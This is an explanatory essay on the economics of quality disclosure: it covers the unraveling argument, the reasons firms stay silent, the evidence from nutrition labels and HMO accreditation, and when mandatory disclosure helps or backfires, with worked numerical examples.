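# Mandatory disclosure and certifiers: what to do when firms do not reveal quality voluntarily

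## Why silence should reveal low quality

Quality disclosure is the release of checkable information about a product's quality, by the firm that sells it or by an outside body. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, traces its American history to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat. Government became involved later, with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to reveal specified information whether or not it is favorable, now covers company accounts, loan terms, nutrition labels and much else.

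Around 1980, economists studying mandatory disclosure laws reasoned that a firm with a good product and the means to prove it has every reason to do so without a law. Once the good firms have disclosed their quality, buyers can infer that the firms that keep quiet have worse products. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that practically every firm will reveal its quality, good or bad, and that a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary. The reasoning is valid, but real markets may not meet its conditions. Much of the later research on disclosure examines which conditions fail and what to do when they do.

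### The disclosure game

A seller has one product and knows its quality. The buyers know only which qualities are possible and how likely each one is. Economists call the seller's privately known quality the seller's *type*, so a type-80 seller has a product of quality 80. The seller moves first, and either shows the buyers proof of the quality or stays silent. The buyers see the proof or its absence, then bid. The seller cares only about the price, and there are no repeat customers and no reputation to protect. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) leaves out repeat customers and reputation on purpose, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to hide.

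What buyers can infer from silence depends largely on what kind of statement the seller can make. *Verifiable information*, also called hard information, is information that its holder can withhold but not fake. Grossman's example is the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check. He contrasts it with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't check, if only because "best" has no agreed definition.

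Several things can keep a seller honest about a diamond's weight. Grossman assumes that the seller puts the claim in a written guarantee and that buyers treat any claim without one as silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. An auditor or the threat of a lawsuit would also work. None of these forces the seller to be precise. The owner of a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing.

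A statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check is *cheap talk*. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can be credible but don't always lead to efficient outcomes, contrary to what economists sometimes assume. Cheap talk can inform when people want much the same thing. It works poorly in a sale because every seller wants buyers to believe that the product is good, whether or not it is. If the words "my product is a 90" raised the price, every seller would say them, and buyers would stop paying more for them. Buyers can rely on proof because only a type-90 seller can prove a 90.

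Grossman argued that warranties can substitute for disclosure of some qualities that a seller cannot describe in a way buyers can check. A lawyer would need hours to explain why past losses were not the lawyer's fault, but can easily offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss, and everyone can see the result afterwards. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers can infer that the seller expects to pay out. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more often.

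### Pricing silence

Suppose that quality can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that the price always equals the quality that buyers expect. Competition between buyers can produce this pricing rule. In *Module 13*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on information economics, two risk-neutral buyers bid against each other until the price reaches the expected quality.

If all sellers stay silent, buyers know only the average quality and pay 50 for any product. A seller of quality 80 then loses 30 and can avoid the loss by showing proof, as can every seller above 50. Once those sellers disclose, the qualities of the silent sellers run from 0 to 50 and average 25. A seller of quality 40, who preferred to stay silent when the price was 50, now does better by showing proof. The process repeats, and each round halves both the range of quality among silent sellers and the price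 they get.

| Round | Qualities still silent | Price of a silent product | Sellers who now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

Economists call this process *unraveling*. It stops only at zero, where the worst seller doesn't care whether to disclose or stay silent because buyers pay nothing either way. The rounds are steps in an argument and need not take any time. If all sellers and buyers can follow the reasoning, they will immediately conclude that every seller above zero discloses and that buyers pay nothing for a silent seller's product.

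A shorter argument for the same result starts from the price, P, of a product whose seller stays silent. Sellers with quality above P disclose and those below P do not, so if qualities are spread evenly from 0, the silent products are worth P/2 on average. If buyers price these products correctly, P must equal P/2, which is true only when P is zero. Smith proves the result for any continuous spread of qualities in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides. The average of the qualities below a given price is always lower than that price, so the price of silent products cannot stay above the worst quality.

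The type-40 seller ends up worse off than if every seller stayed silent, receiving 40 instead of 50. It still discloses, because the better sellers have already done so and buyers would now pay a silent seller less than 40. Sellers as a group gain nothing, because the average price is 50 whether everyone hides or everyone reveals. Disclosure only moves money from bad sellers to good ones. Smith concludes that if disclosure cost anything, a firm that did not yet know its own type would want to commit never to disclose. Information about quality benefits society only if it changes what people do. According to Dranove and Jin, it can do this mainly by matching buyers with products that suit them, pushing sellers to improve, or driving the worst out of the market. None of these happens in the example, where quality is fixed and every product finds a buyer. The example therefore shows what sellers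 reveal, but not how much society gains from it.

### The theorem and its forerunner

George Akerlof described the "lemons" problem in 1970. When buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they pay a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars decline to sell at that price, so the average falls and more owners withdraw. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, saw that owners of above-average products could get their quality certified instead of leaving the market. He worked through labor market examples in which certification "unravels from the top down", and Dranove and Jin credit him with the first use of the term. As in Akerlof's account, the sellers with the highest quality leave first and lower the average for the rest, but they leave only the uncertified group and continue to sell.

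Grossman proved the idea for a single seller. He thought the result was fairly obvious with many competing sellers, because good sellers want to set themselves apart from bad ones. The hard case was a monopolist with a new product, because buyers have never dealt with the seller and have no one to compare it with. He imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They should conclude that a box without a label is empty. In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has stated, and the seller, foreseeing this, does best to state the truth in full.

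The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two sellers offer products of different quality but make the same statement, so buyers cannot tell them apart. The price must then fall between what the two products are worth, and the better seller gets less than its product's value. But that seller could have charged the full value by proving the product's exact quality, so it was not maximizing profit. Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller. The result therefore extends to new products, but the reasoning is demanding for buyers, who must work out the motives of a seller they do not know.

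Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may conceal any of the data but may not misreport it. Milgrom called this a persuasion game, and his proof also works for the example of 0 to 100. Any seller can get a price equal to its own quality by proving that quality, so in equilibrium no seller gets less. Buyers who are right on average pay 50 on average, which is the average quality. Since no seller gets less than its product is worth, no seller can get more by passing for better than it is.

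Milgrom had to exclude the odd case in which the buyer ignores every report. The salesman then might as well report nothing useful, and neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it requires a buyer who would ignore even solid proof of high quality. Milgrom therefore required the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, and showed that every equilibrium then leads to full disclosure. He described the buyer's attitude in these equilibria as "extreme skepticism".

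Milgrom also studied a variant in which the buyer can absorb only a few of many pieces of data. He found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favorable few, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown.

### What the argument takes for granted

Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for unraveling and describe several of them as strong. Five do most of the work.

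Disclosure has to be free, because the gain from disclosing shrinks with each round. A type-100 seller gains 50 points by disclosing in the first round, while a type-2 seller gains less than half a point in the sixth. Any charge for producing or publishing the proof will stop the unraveling before it reaches the lowest types.

For silence to reveal low quality, buyers also have to know that the seller is informed. A seller who might never have tested the product has an innocent reason to say nothing. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can always tell when the salesman is withholding something.

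The proof must be impossible to fake, or a type-5 seller will produce the same documents as a type-90 seller and buyers will be unable to use them to tell the two apart. Researchers disagree about how close to perfect the proof must be. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents unraveling, but *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* shows that qualities can still separate fully when the model includes buyers' decisions about whether to buy.

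Buyers must also be skeptical, which is perhaps the most demanding of the five conditions. They have to notice that information is missing, ask why, and conclude the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, summarize this attitude as "no news is bad news". If buyers instead assume that undisclosed quality is about average, every below-average seller has a reason to keep quiet.

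Finally, buyers must agree on what counts as better. Grossman assumed identical consumers and ranked qualities by what those consumers would pay. This assumption is harmless for the number of apples in a box, but not for the firmness of a mattress. Some people want a hard mattress and others a soft one, so when a seller doesn't disclose firmness, there is no single worst case for all buyers to assume.

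The remaining conditions are more technical. For example, buyers must know how quality varies across the market, and competing sellers must not adjust their disclosures in response to one another.

### What is left for a law to do

If all of these conditions hold and a legislature orders every seller in the example to publish its quality, the order can change the behavior of only the lowest-quality seller, whose price was zero and stays zero. The type-80 and type-8 sellers would have published anyway. Buyers learn nothing they had not already worked out, so any money spent administering the order is wasted.

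Grossman drew this conclusion himself, but only about laws that compel sellers to disclose quality. His argument leaves those laws without a purpose, but it relies heavily on laws against lying, or on warranties that do the same job. He also allowed that a duty to disclose might help where quality is so vague that the buyer does not know what to ask, as with the countless possible defects of a house. He warned readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution" because the theorem no longer holds when disclosure is costly. The question has stayed open since, and Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, returned to persuasion games to ask, among other things, what role remains for laws and regulations.

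If sellers do stay silent, a government can compel them to reveal what they know, or a *certifier* can supply the proof. A certifier is a third party that examines a product or firm and reports something about it to others. Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that sellers often get their verifiable information from certifiers.

In artificial intelligence, developers are in the seller's position, since they know more about their models' risks than users, governments and the public do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, so they would seldom have to start from nothing to disclose it.

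## Why firms stay silent in practice

When one of the conditions for unraveling fails, the process usually stops partway, with sellers above some cutoff quality disclosing and those below it staying silent. The cutoff depends on which condition fails and by how much. The effects of most of these failures can be quantified using the example in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

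### Proof that costs money

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect a product's quality to be, and a seller must pay 10 to prove its quality. If every seller is silent, each gets 50, so disclosure is profitable only for sellers above 60. Once those sellers disclose, the silent products average 30, so sellers above 40 disclose too. The threshold then falls to 30, 25 and 22.5, and continues to fall by smaller amounts but never goes below 20, so sellers below 20 stay silent.

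If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every seller below quality t stays silent, buyers pay t/2 for a product of undisclosed quality. When disclosure costs 10, a seller of quality t that discloses keeps t − 10, which is more than t/2 only if t is above 20. So a fifth of sellers stay silent and receive 10 each, the average value of their products. The cutoff is twice the disclosure cost until that cost reaches 50. At that point nobody discloses, because even a seller of quality 100 would keep only 50, which it could get by staying silent.

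Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that when disclosure costs money, firms disclose more than is good for society. In the example, four-fifths of sellers spend 10 each on proof that only shifts money among them. Jovanovic warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

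Disclosure can lower a firm's value even when there is no fee. In Verrecchia's 1983 model of company reporting, a manager observes a signal of the firm's value and can reveal or withhold it. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, explains that revealing the signal lowers the firm's final value by a fixed "proprietary cost". The manager therefore withholds every signal below a threshold, as in the example. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. For example, a firm that announces a promising formula also informs its competitors. Cheaper printing or a free website would not reduce this cost.

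### Sellers who may not know

Dye gave a different explanation in 1985, which is that bad sellers can pass for ignorant ones.

Take 200 sellers, of whom 100 have tested their product and 100 have not. Buyers cannot tell which are which, and a seller that has not tested has no way to prove it. The untested products average 50. If the informed sellers below quality t keep quiet, there are t of them, and their products average t/2. The average quality of all silent products, and so their price, is

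(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

The informed seller at the cutoff gets the same price from disclosing as from staying silent, so the price for staying silent must equal t. The equation then simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41 and about four in ten informed sellers hide their quality.

Jung and Kwon worked out in 1988 how the cutoff in Dye's model moves with the share of sellers who are uninformed. In the example, the cutoff is 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of that share. Because of the square root, even a small share of uninformed sellers lets many informed ones stay silent. If nine in ten sellers are informed, the cutoff is still about 24, and if 99 in 100 are, it is about 9. The share of all sellers who stay silent is also s. When only one seller in ten is uninformed, about 32% stay silent, and two-thirds of those are withholding what they know.

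When half the sellers are informed, buyers pay 41 for a product whose seller stays silent, which is what such products are worth on average. The sellers who lose are those who do not know their own quality. Their products are worth 50 on average but sell for 41, because buyers cannot tell them apart from the products of informed sellers who are hiding low quality.

A firm can excuse its silence by claiming not to know its product's quality only if buyers believe the claim. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, recount Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 argument that if learning the quality costs nothing, a firm cannot credibly claim ignorance, so it learns the quality and discloses it. Claiming ignorance therefore protects sellers best where tests are expensive or unreliable, or where buyers don't know what the seller would normally check.

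### Buyers who are not suspicious enough

Some buyers may infer nothing from a firm's silence. Levin and colleagues describe a model by Hirshleifer and co-authors in which one group of buyers reasons correctly about silent firms, while another keeps its earlier beliefs. In the example, the second group would value a silent firm's product at 50, no matter which firms have already disclosed.

Suppose half the buyers are trusting and the price is the average of the two groups' valuations. Trusting buyers value a silent product at 50 and skeptical buyers value it at t/2, so its price is 25 + t/4. The cutoff is the value of t that equals this price, about 33. If every buyer is trusting, the cutoff is 50 and unraveling ends after its first round. If only one in ten buyers is trusting, the cutoff falls to about 9.

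| What fails | Informed sellers who stay silent | Price of a silent product | What silent products are worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | only type 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof costs 10 | below 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One seller in ten is uninformed | below 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Half of sellers are uninformed | below 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Half of buyers are trusting | below 33 | 33 | 17 |

A researcher who knew only the cutoff, for example that the worst third of sellers were silent, could not tell whether proof was costly, sellers were sometimes uninformed or buyers were naive. The last two columns show how naivety differs. When proof is costly or sellers may be uninformed, buyers are still right on average about the silent group, but naive buyers overpay, here paying about double. To separate naivety from the other two causes, researchers therefore have to measure what buyers believe about silent sellers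 and compare it with the truth.

Buyers can also fail to use what sellers disclose. In a model by Fishman and Hagerty, which Levin and colleagues summarize, some buyers see that a seller has disclosed something but cannot understand it. These buyers are rational and infer what they can from the price and the fact of disclosure. Yet in some equilibria neither good nor bad sellers disclose, even though disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin add that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital or doctor is above average, which gives a hospital with a mediocre score little reason to publish it.

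### Rivals and differing tastes

In the example, a seller that proves an extra 30 points of quality raises its price by 30, but a firm with a close competitor cannot raise its price that much. Levin and colleagues modeled two firms at opposite ends of a line, with buyers spread along it. A buyer's position represents taste, such as a preferred flavor, and all buyers like quality. Each firm knows its own quality, decides whether to pay for disclosure, and then sets a price. If disclosure raises a firm's perceived quality by 30 points, the firm raises its price by only 10, because its rival cuts its own price by 10. The firm also wins some customers, but not enough to make up for the smaller price increase.

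With less to gain, more firms decide that proof is not worth its cost. If quality is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the formula in Levin and colleagues' paper gives a cutoff of about 33 when disclosure costs a firm 10 for each unit it expects to sell, compared with 20 in the example without a rival. The comparison is rough, since the figure of 33 depends on how much buyers in the model care about taste. The direction is still surprising, because one would expect competition to increase disclosure. Levin and colleagues found that a monopolist owning both products would disclose more on average than two competing firms, since it would keep all the benefit for itself. But if disclosure is free, the cutoff in their two-firm model falls to zero, so competition in that model reduces disclosure only when disclosure is costly.

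In other models, firms stay silent even when disclosure is free. In Board (2009), two firms know each other's quality, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for higher quality. The better firm always discloses, but the other stays silent if its quality is nearly as high. If it proved that its quality was 78 when its rival's was 80, buyers would see two almost identical products and choose the cheaper one, and the price war would wipe out most of the profit. It earns more by letting buyers assume its quality is lower and selling to people who do not care much about quality.

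Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that a high-quality firm may also prefer silence. In their model, two firms differ in location, and each can have high or low quality. Some buyers want only an adequate product, while others value every increase in quality. Under certain mixes of these tastes, news about quality makes buyers see the firms as closer substitutes and switch more readily when one raises its price, so both firms have to charge less. A high-quality firm can then lose more from lower prices than it gains from its good reputation. A low-quality firm has the more ordinary worry that some customers will leave altogether.

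Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that the result holds only for some patterns of taste. As suggestive evidence, they note that whole industries have fought disclosure rules. American car dealers lobbied against a federal inspection and disclosure rule for used cars in 1976, restaurants opposed hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals resisted compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. If all but the worst firms gained by revealing their quality, their trade associations would have little reason to spend money keeping disclosure optional. However, firms facing high costs or naive customers would lobby in the same way.

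Differences in taste can keep even a monopolist from disclosing. Suppose that a mattress is equally likely to be hard or soft, and that half of buyers want each kind. Each buyer would pay 100 for the right mattress and 20 for the wrong one. A seller that does not state the firmness can charge everyone 60. If it proves that the mattress is hard, it can charge 100, but only half the buyers will pay, so it earns an average of 50 per buyer, less than it would by staying silent. *Private disclosure* (de Meza 1984) concludes that a truthful monopolist with no disclosure costs will never withhold socially valuable information from identical rational buyers, but may reveal too little when buyers have different preferences and do not rank the products the same way.

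A firm may also keep quiet about a strength because announcing it would hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example, from work by Milgrom and Roberts, of a cigarette maker whose product is less harmful than other brands. Saying so would remind smokers that all cigarettes are harmful, and total demand could fall by more than the firm would gain.

### Silence in the laboratory

In a real market, costs, doubt, naivety and competition can all operate at once, and researchers rarely know what buyers believe about a silent firm. Jin and colleagues therefore tested disclosure in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decides whether to share it with a receiver, who then acts on the information or on its absence. The game rules out most of the explanations above because it has only one sender, who always has the information and pays nothing to share it. It therefore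 tests whether receivers are suspicious enough of silence and whether senders expect them to be.

Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling stopped partway. Jin and colleagues also asked participants to state their beliefs, and found that how much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were correct on average, which indicates that senders had not misunderstood the game and were right to expect to gain by staying silent.

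The receivers made the error, because many of them believed that undisclosed information was better than it was. Their actions closely followed their stated beliefs, which suggests that they were not simply being careless or generous. This is the situation in the last row of the table, where buyers value products with undisclosed quality above their true average. Silence was therefore a sensible response to these receivers, and teaching senders the theory would have changed little.

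The lack of skepticism appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding may learn to distrust them, but many purchases never provide that feedback. A diner can eat the same salad dressing for years without discovering how much fat is in it, and most people have heart surgery at most once. Unlike laboratory receivers, however, real buyers can sometimes turn to journalists or to an employer with expert staff.

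### Salad dressing

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American food makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used label information and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressing before and after the law. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Mathios took this as evidence that unraveling was an important force in the market, but the unraveling was clearly incomplete.

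Every explanation with a quality cutoff for disclosure predicts that the best products will carry labels and the worst will not, so we cannot use that pattern to tell which explanation is right. Some are less plausible here than others, though. A manufacturer knows its own recipe or can easily have it tested, and buyers probably realize this, so they are unlikely to attribute a missing label to ignorance. Labels are also cheap, so their cost could explain why a few of the highest-fat dressings had none, but is unlikely to explain why most of the higher-fat dressings were unlabeled.

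Dranove and Jin note that fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and that those with the most fat lost significant sales once they had to carry a label. Shoppers had evidently not been assuming the worst about every unlabeled bottle. This is weaker evidence of naivety than it seems, because the worst members of a silent group will always lose when their quality comes out. In the example with a cost of 10, a type-0 product sells for 10 while its seller is silent and for nothing once buyers learn the truth, even though those buyers were right on average. A better test of naivety is whether the silent group as a whole loses, as it would in the example with trusting buyers, where the average price would fall from 33 to 17. Taste also complicates the evidence, since shoppers who like a rich dressing have no reason to regard a missing fat label as bad news.

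### Health plans

Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are American health insurers that generally cover care only from doctors in their own network. Members find it hard to judge the quality of that care. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent non-profit, began to accredit HMOs that applied. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) examines which HMOs applied up to 1998 and why the rest did not.

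HMOs paid a $10,000 application fee for accreditation and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 preparing for the review. By the end of 1998, 36% of HMOs had applied, but these covered 69% of all HMO patients. Large plans can spread a fixed expense over more members, so this gap is roughly what we would expect if cost kept some HMOs from applying.

The committee ran a second scheme that makes cost look less important. From 1996 it invited all licensed HMOs to take part in a public report on measures such as breast cancer screening and child immunization, together with a survey of members. Participation was free, although plans still had to gather the data, and only about 30% took part each year. According to Dranove and Jin, some plans reported their results to the committee and then told it not to publish them in a way that identified the plan. Because these plans already had their results, neither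 the cost of measurement nor ignorance of their own quality can explain their silence. Buyers' doubt about whether a plan had results is harder to rule out, because people choosing a plan might not have known that the unpublished results existed.

Jin was mainly interested in how competition affects disclosure. In the simplest unraveling theory, the number of rivals makes no difference to a firm's decision. Jin compared this theory with three alternatives. In the first, the first firm to disclose has to teach consumers what the quality measures mean, and its rivals benefit without having to do the same. In the second, firms use disclosure to show that they have chosen different levels of quality. In the third, a firm sets itself apart simply by disclosing.

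| Explanation | Where disclosure starts | Disclosure rate with more rivals | Response to rivals' disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unraveling | no link to competition | unchanged | none |
| Teaching consumers helps rivals | least competitive markets | may fall | do the same |
| Firms differ in disclosed quality | no clear prediction | may rise | no clear prediction |
| Firms differ in whether they disclose | most competitive markets | could go either way | do the opposite |
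| Jin's findings | most competitive markets | fell | opposite in crowded markets |

Jin compared about 3,000 counties over eight years, adjusting for costs and local demand. Counties with more HMOs got their first accreditation application earlier and were more likely to have at least one applicant. But they were less likely to have every HMO apply, and a smaller share of their HMOs applied. For an individual HMO, one more competitor was associated with a 10% lower chance of applying for the first time. In markets with few HMOs, they tended weakly to make the same choice as their rivals, but in crowded markets they tended to make the opposite choice.

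Local conditions that the data do not capture might make plans in the same county behave alike or differently. Jin therefore looked at the rivals' sister plans, which belonged to the same parent companies but served other regions. Their decisions resembled the rivals' but should not have depended on conditions in the county. Jin found the same pattern using these plans.

These results are consistent with firms using the act of disclosure to stand out. The accreditation system makes this plausible. More than 60% of applicants received full accreditation, so it distinguished a plan only from plans without it. When several competitors already have full accreditation, getting it helps a plan less, and the plan may prefer to compete on price or choice of doctors.

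Jin does not claim that competition causes silence, because plans that disclose may prefer to move into areas with few other HMOs, which would produce the same correlation. The study's results contradict the simplest theory and fit one account of competition better than the others, but the study has no direct measure of what consumers thought of the silent plans.

Dranove and Jin also cite a 2006 study by Jin and Sorensen. Plans that allowed publication had better scores on average than plans that refused, but some that refused had better scores than some that published. If all plans faced the same costs and the same buyers, they would share a single quality cutoff, and every published score would be higher than every hidden one. Either the cutoff differs from plan to plan, or some plans have reasons for silence that have little to do with their scores.

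One such reason is that a high score can attract customers an insurer does not want. People who expect to need a lot of care have the most reason to look for a good plan, and they are expensive to insure. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, argued that plans withhold information if they expect it to attract these high-risk members. Jung found that unraveling led to some disclosure about HMOs, but not full disclosure.

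Low scores also mattered. A 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined whether HMOs' scores in 1997 and 1998 predicted which plans would withdraw from public reporting a year later. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, quotes co-author Danny McCormick as saying that many HMOs were "manipulating the system" and making the public think their quality was better than it was. A plan that published its scores last year can hardly claim never to have measured its quality. If it still benefits from withdrawing, that is probably because members do not notice the missing score or do not ask why it has gone.

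## When compelled disclosure helps and when it backfires

When sellers do not reveal quality voluntarily, governments often order them to disclose it. Incomplete unraveling alone does not justify a mandate, because disclosure can cost more than the information is worth. The case for a mandate depends on why sellers kept quiet and on what buyers or others would do with the information.

### Disclosure that only moves money

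In the example with qualities from 0 to 100, when proof costs 10, sellers above 20 disclose and the rest sell for 10. If a law makes the rest disclose too, a seller with quality 15 gets 15 but pays 10 for the proof, so it keeps 5 instead of 10. A seller with quality 5 would lose money on the sale. On average, the sellers forced to disclose are each 10 worse off than before if they stay in the market. Buyers gain nothing, since they already paid the right price on average, and sellers above 20 earn the same as before.

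Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, describe a key result of earlier theory, that either sellers disclose without a law or, if they don't, nobody prefers a mandate. Jovanovic went further and concluded that the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure. In the example, a subsidy of 40 on each such sale would end spending on proof. If every seller stayed silent, each would get 50 from the buyer and 40 from the government. Even a type-100 seller would gain nothing by disclosing, because it would also keep 90 after paying for the proof.

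A mandate might reduce this spending if it covered only bad news. In *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue derive an efficient policy in which firms below a lower threshold must disclose, firms above an upper threshold choose to, and those in between stay silent. Because the worst firms must disclose, buyers have less reason to distrust a silent firm, so middling firms have less need to pay for proof. But such a mandate does not always reduce spending. In the example, forcing sellers below 30 to disclose moves the silent group from 0–20 to 30–50, and four-fifths of sellers still pay.

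The result can be different when disclosure changes who buys. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, start from the rule that a person should have a product only if they value it at no less than its production cost plus its expected harm. Suppose a product costs 10 to make and is equally likely to cause no harm or 40 of harm. Its expected harm is 20, so without further information only people who value it at 30 or more should have it. That wrongly excludes someone who values it at 20 if the product turns out to be harmless, and wrongly includes someone who values it at 40 if it turns out to be harmful. Disclosing whether the product is harmful corrects both mistakes.

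Whether a mandate helps also depends on whose gains count. In the two-firm model of Levin and colleagues, firms disclose less than would be best for consumers, but the conclusion changes when profits count too.

### Buyers who misread silence or disclosure

In Fishman and Hagerty's model, sellers may not disclose voluntarily when too few customers can understand the disclosure. A mandate then benefits the customers who do understand, makes no difference to the others and harms the seller. Fishman and Hagerty therefore expect to find mandates in markets where product information is hard to understand.

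A mandate can also help buyers who do not draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. In the version of the example where half the buyers are trusting, products whose sellers stay silent sell for 33 but are worth 17 on average. Free and complete disclosure would bring each price down to what the product is worth, saving buyers about 17 per product on average.

Manili (2024) argues in *Silent Greenwashing* that naive buyers can cause careful ones to make mistakes too. The example is a yogurt in a French supermarket with a label that says it is organic but not where the milk comes from. Shoppers there prefer French milk for ecological reasons. Naive shoppers assume the milk could be French and, through wishful thinking, believe that it is. Careful shoppers realize that a producer using French milk would have said so. But producers using Spanish or New Zealand milk both have a reason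 to keep quiet, since naive shoppers may take either for French. Careful shoppers then believe the milk is Spanish, the more agreeable possibility. A producer using New Zealand milk thus misleads both groups without making a false statement.

Shoppers cannot taste where the milk came from, so experience does not correct their beliefs. They then underestimate the difference between clean and dirty products and pay less extra for the clean ones. Manili argues that this weakens firms' incentive to develop cleaner methods and that mandatory disclosure would restore it.

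Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that only some consumers know is possible. The firm is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware, because disclosure would alert them to the risk. It discloses more when it can inform the aware consumers separately without alerting the rest. Li and colleagues see this as a possible reason for a regulator to intervene.

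Even when a mandate corrects buyers' errors, it may not leave them better off. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model competing firms and some consumers who are not suspicious enough when a firm stays silent about quality. They find that mandatory disclosure restores efficiency but shifts gains from consumers to firms, probably because firms compete less on price once buyers can see how their products differ. Information campaigns are also risky in this model because they may encourage firms to exploit the consumers who remain naive.

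### Common measures

Firms that disclose voluntarily can choose what to measure. One lender can truthfully advertise a low monthly payment and another a low interest rate, and a borrower still won't know which loan is cheaper. Mandates usually prescribe a format. Dranove and Jin give two examples. The 1968 Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to disclose the key terms and all the costs of a loan, and American carmakers must measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency.

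This argument mainly supports a common standard, which does not have to be compulsory. American health plans had a shared set of measures, but most did not take part. A mandate adds the missing firms, so buyers can compare all of them. The drawback is that officials decide what to measure. Dranove and Jin observe that mandates often concentrate on health and safety and leave out other things buyers want to know, such as how food tastes.

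### Harm to people outside the sale

In the examples so far, the person who pays for a product also benefits from its quality. Suppose instead that a factory's air pollution does 20 of harm to its neighbors for each unit it makes, and that a filter costing 5 per unit would prevent the harm. The customers live elsewhere and would pay the same with or without the filter. They have no reason to lower their offers if the factory does not mention a filter, so the factory gains nothing by disclosing whether it has one.

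Now suppose that customers bear a tenth of the harm, or care enough about the neighbors to act as if they did, so a unit made without a filter is worth 2 less to them. If proof is free, unraveling works perfectly. Any factory with a filter would show it, and buyers would correctly conclude that a factory that shows nothing has none. But the filter costs 5 and raises the price by only 2, so no factory installs one, and the neighbors suffer 20 of harm that a filter would have prevented. When most of the victims are not customers, even complete disclosure gives firms too little reward for safety.

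A disclosure mandate does not change what customers are willing to pay to protect other people. It can help only if the information reaches people who can influence the firm in other ways, such as neighbors who can campaign, regulators who can set limits or victims who can sue. The 1986 Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which produces the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic releases, refers to one such audience, the community, in its name. Customers do sometimes punish harm to strangers. Manili cites the 1990s boycott of Nike over child labor, after which the company improved its labor policies. But the size of that penalty depends on customers' consciences and may be unrelated to the size of the harm.

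### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

The main objection to mandates is that they may discourage firms from gathering information they do not yet have. Manufacturers often choose whether to investigate a risk, and they may decide not to if they will have to publish the result.

Suppose a product's quality is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and the price again equals expected quality. A firm can learn its product's quality from a test that costs k, which is less than 1/4. Buyers cannot see whether a firm has tested.

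If disclosure is voluntary and no firm tests, every product sells for 1/2. A firm that then tests has an even chance of proving that its quality is 1. If the result is 0, it hides the result and still gets 1/2. Its expected price is 3/4, so it gains 1/4 from testing, which is more than the test's cost, k. As more firms test, more of those that disclose nothing are hiding a bad result, and the price of undisclosed products falls. When half the firms have tested, that price is 1/3 and the gain from testing has risen to 1/3. When all have tested, buyers know that any undisclosed product has quality 0 and pay nothing for it. So every firm tests, and each earns 1/2 − k on average.

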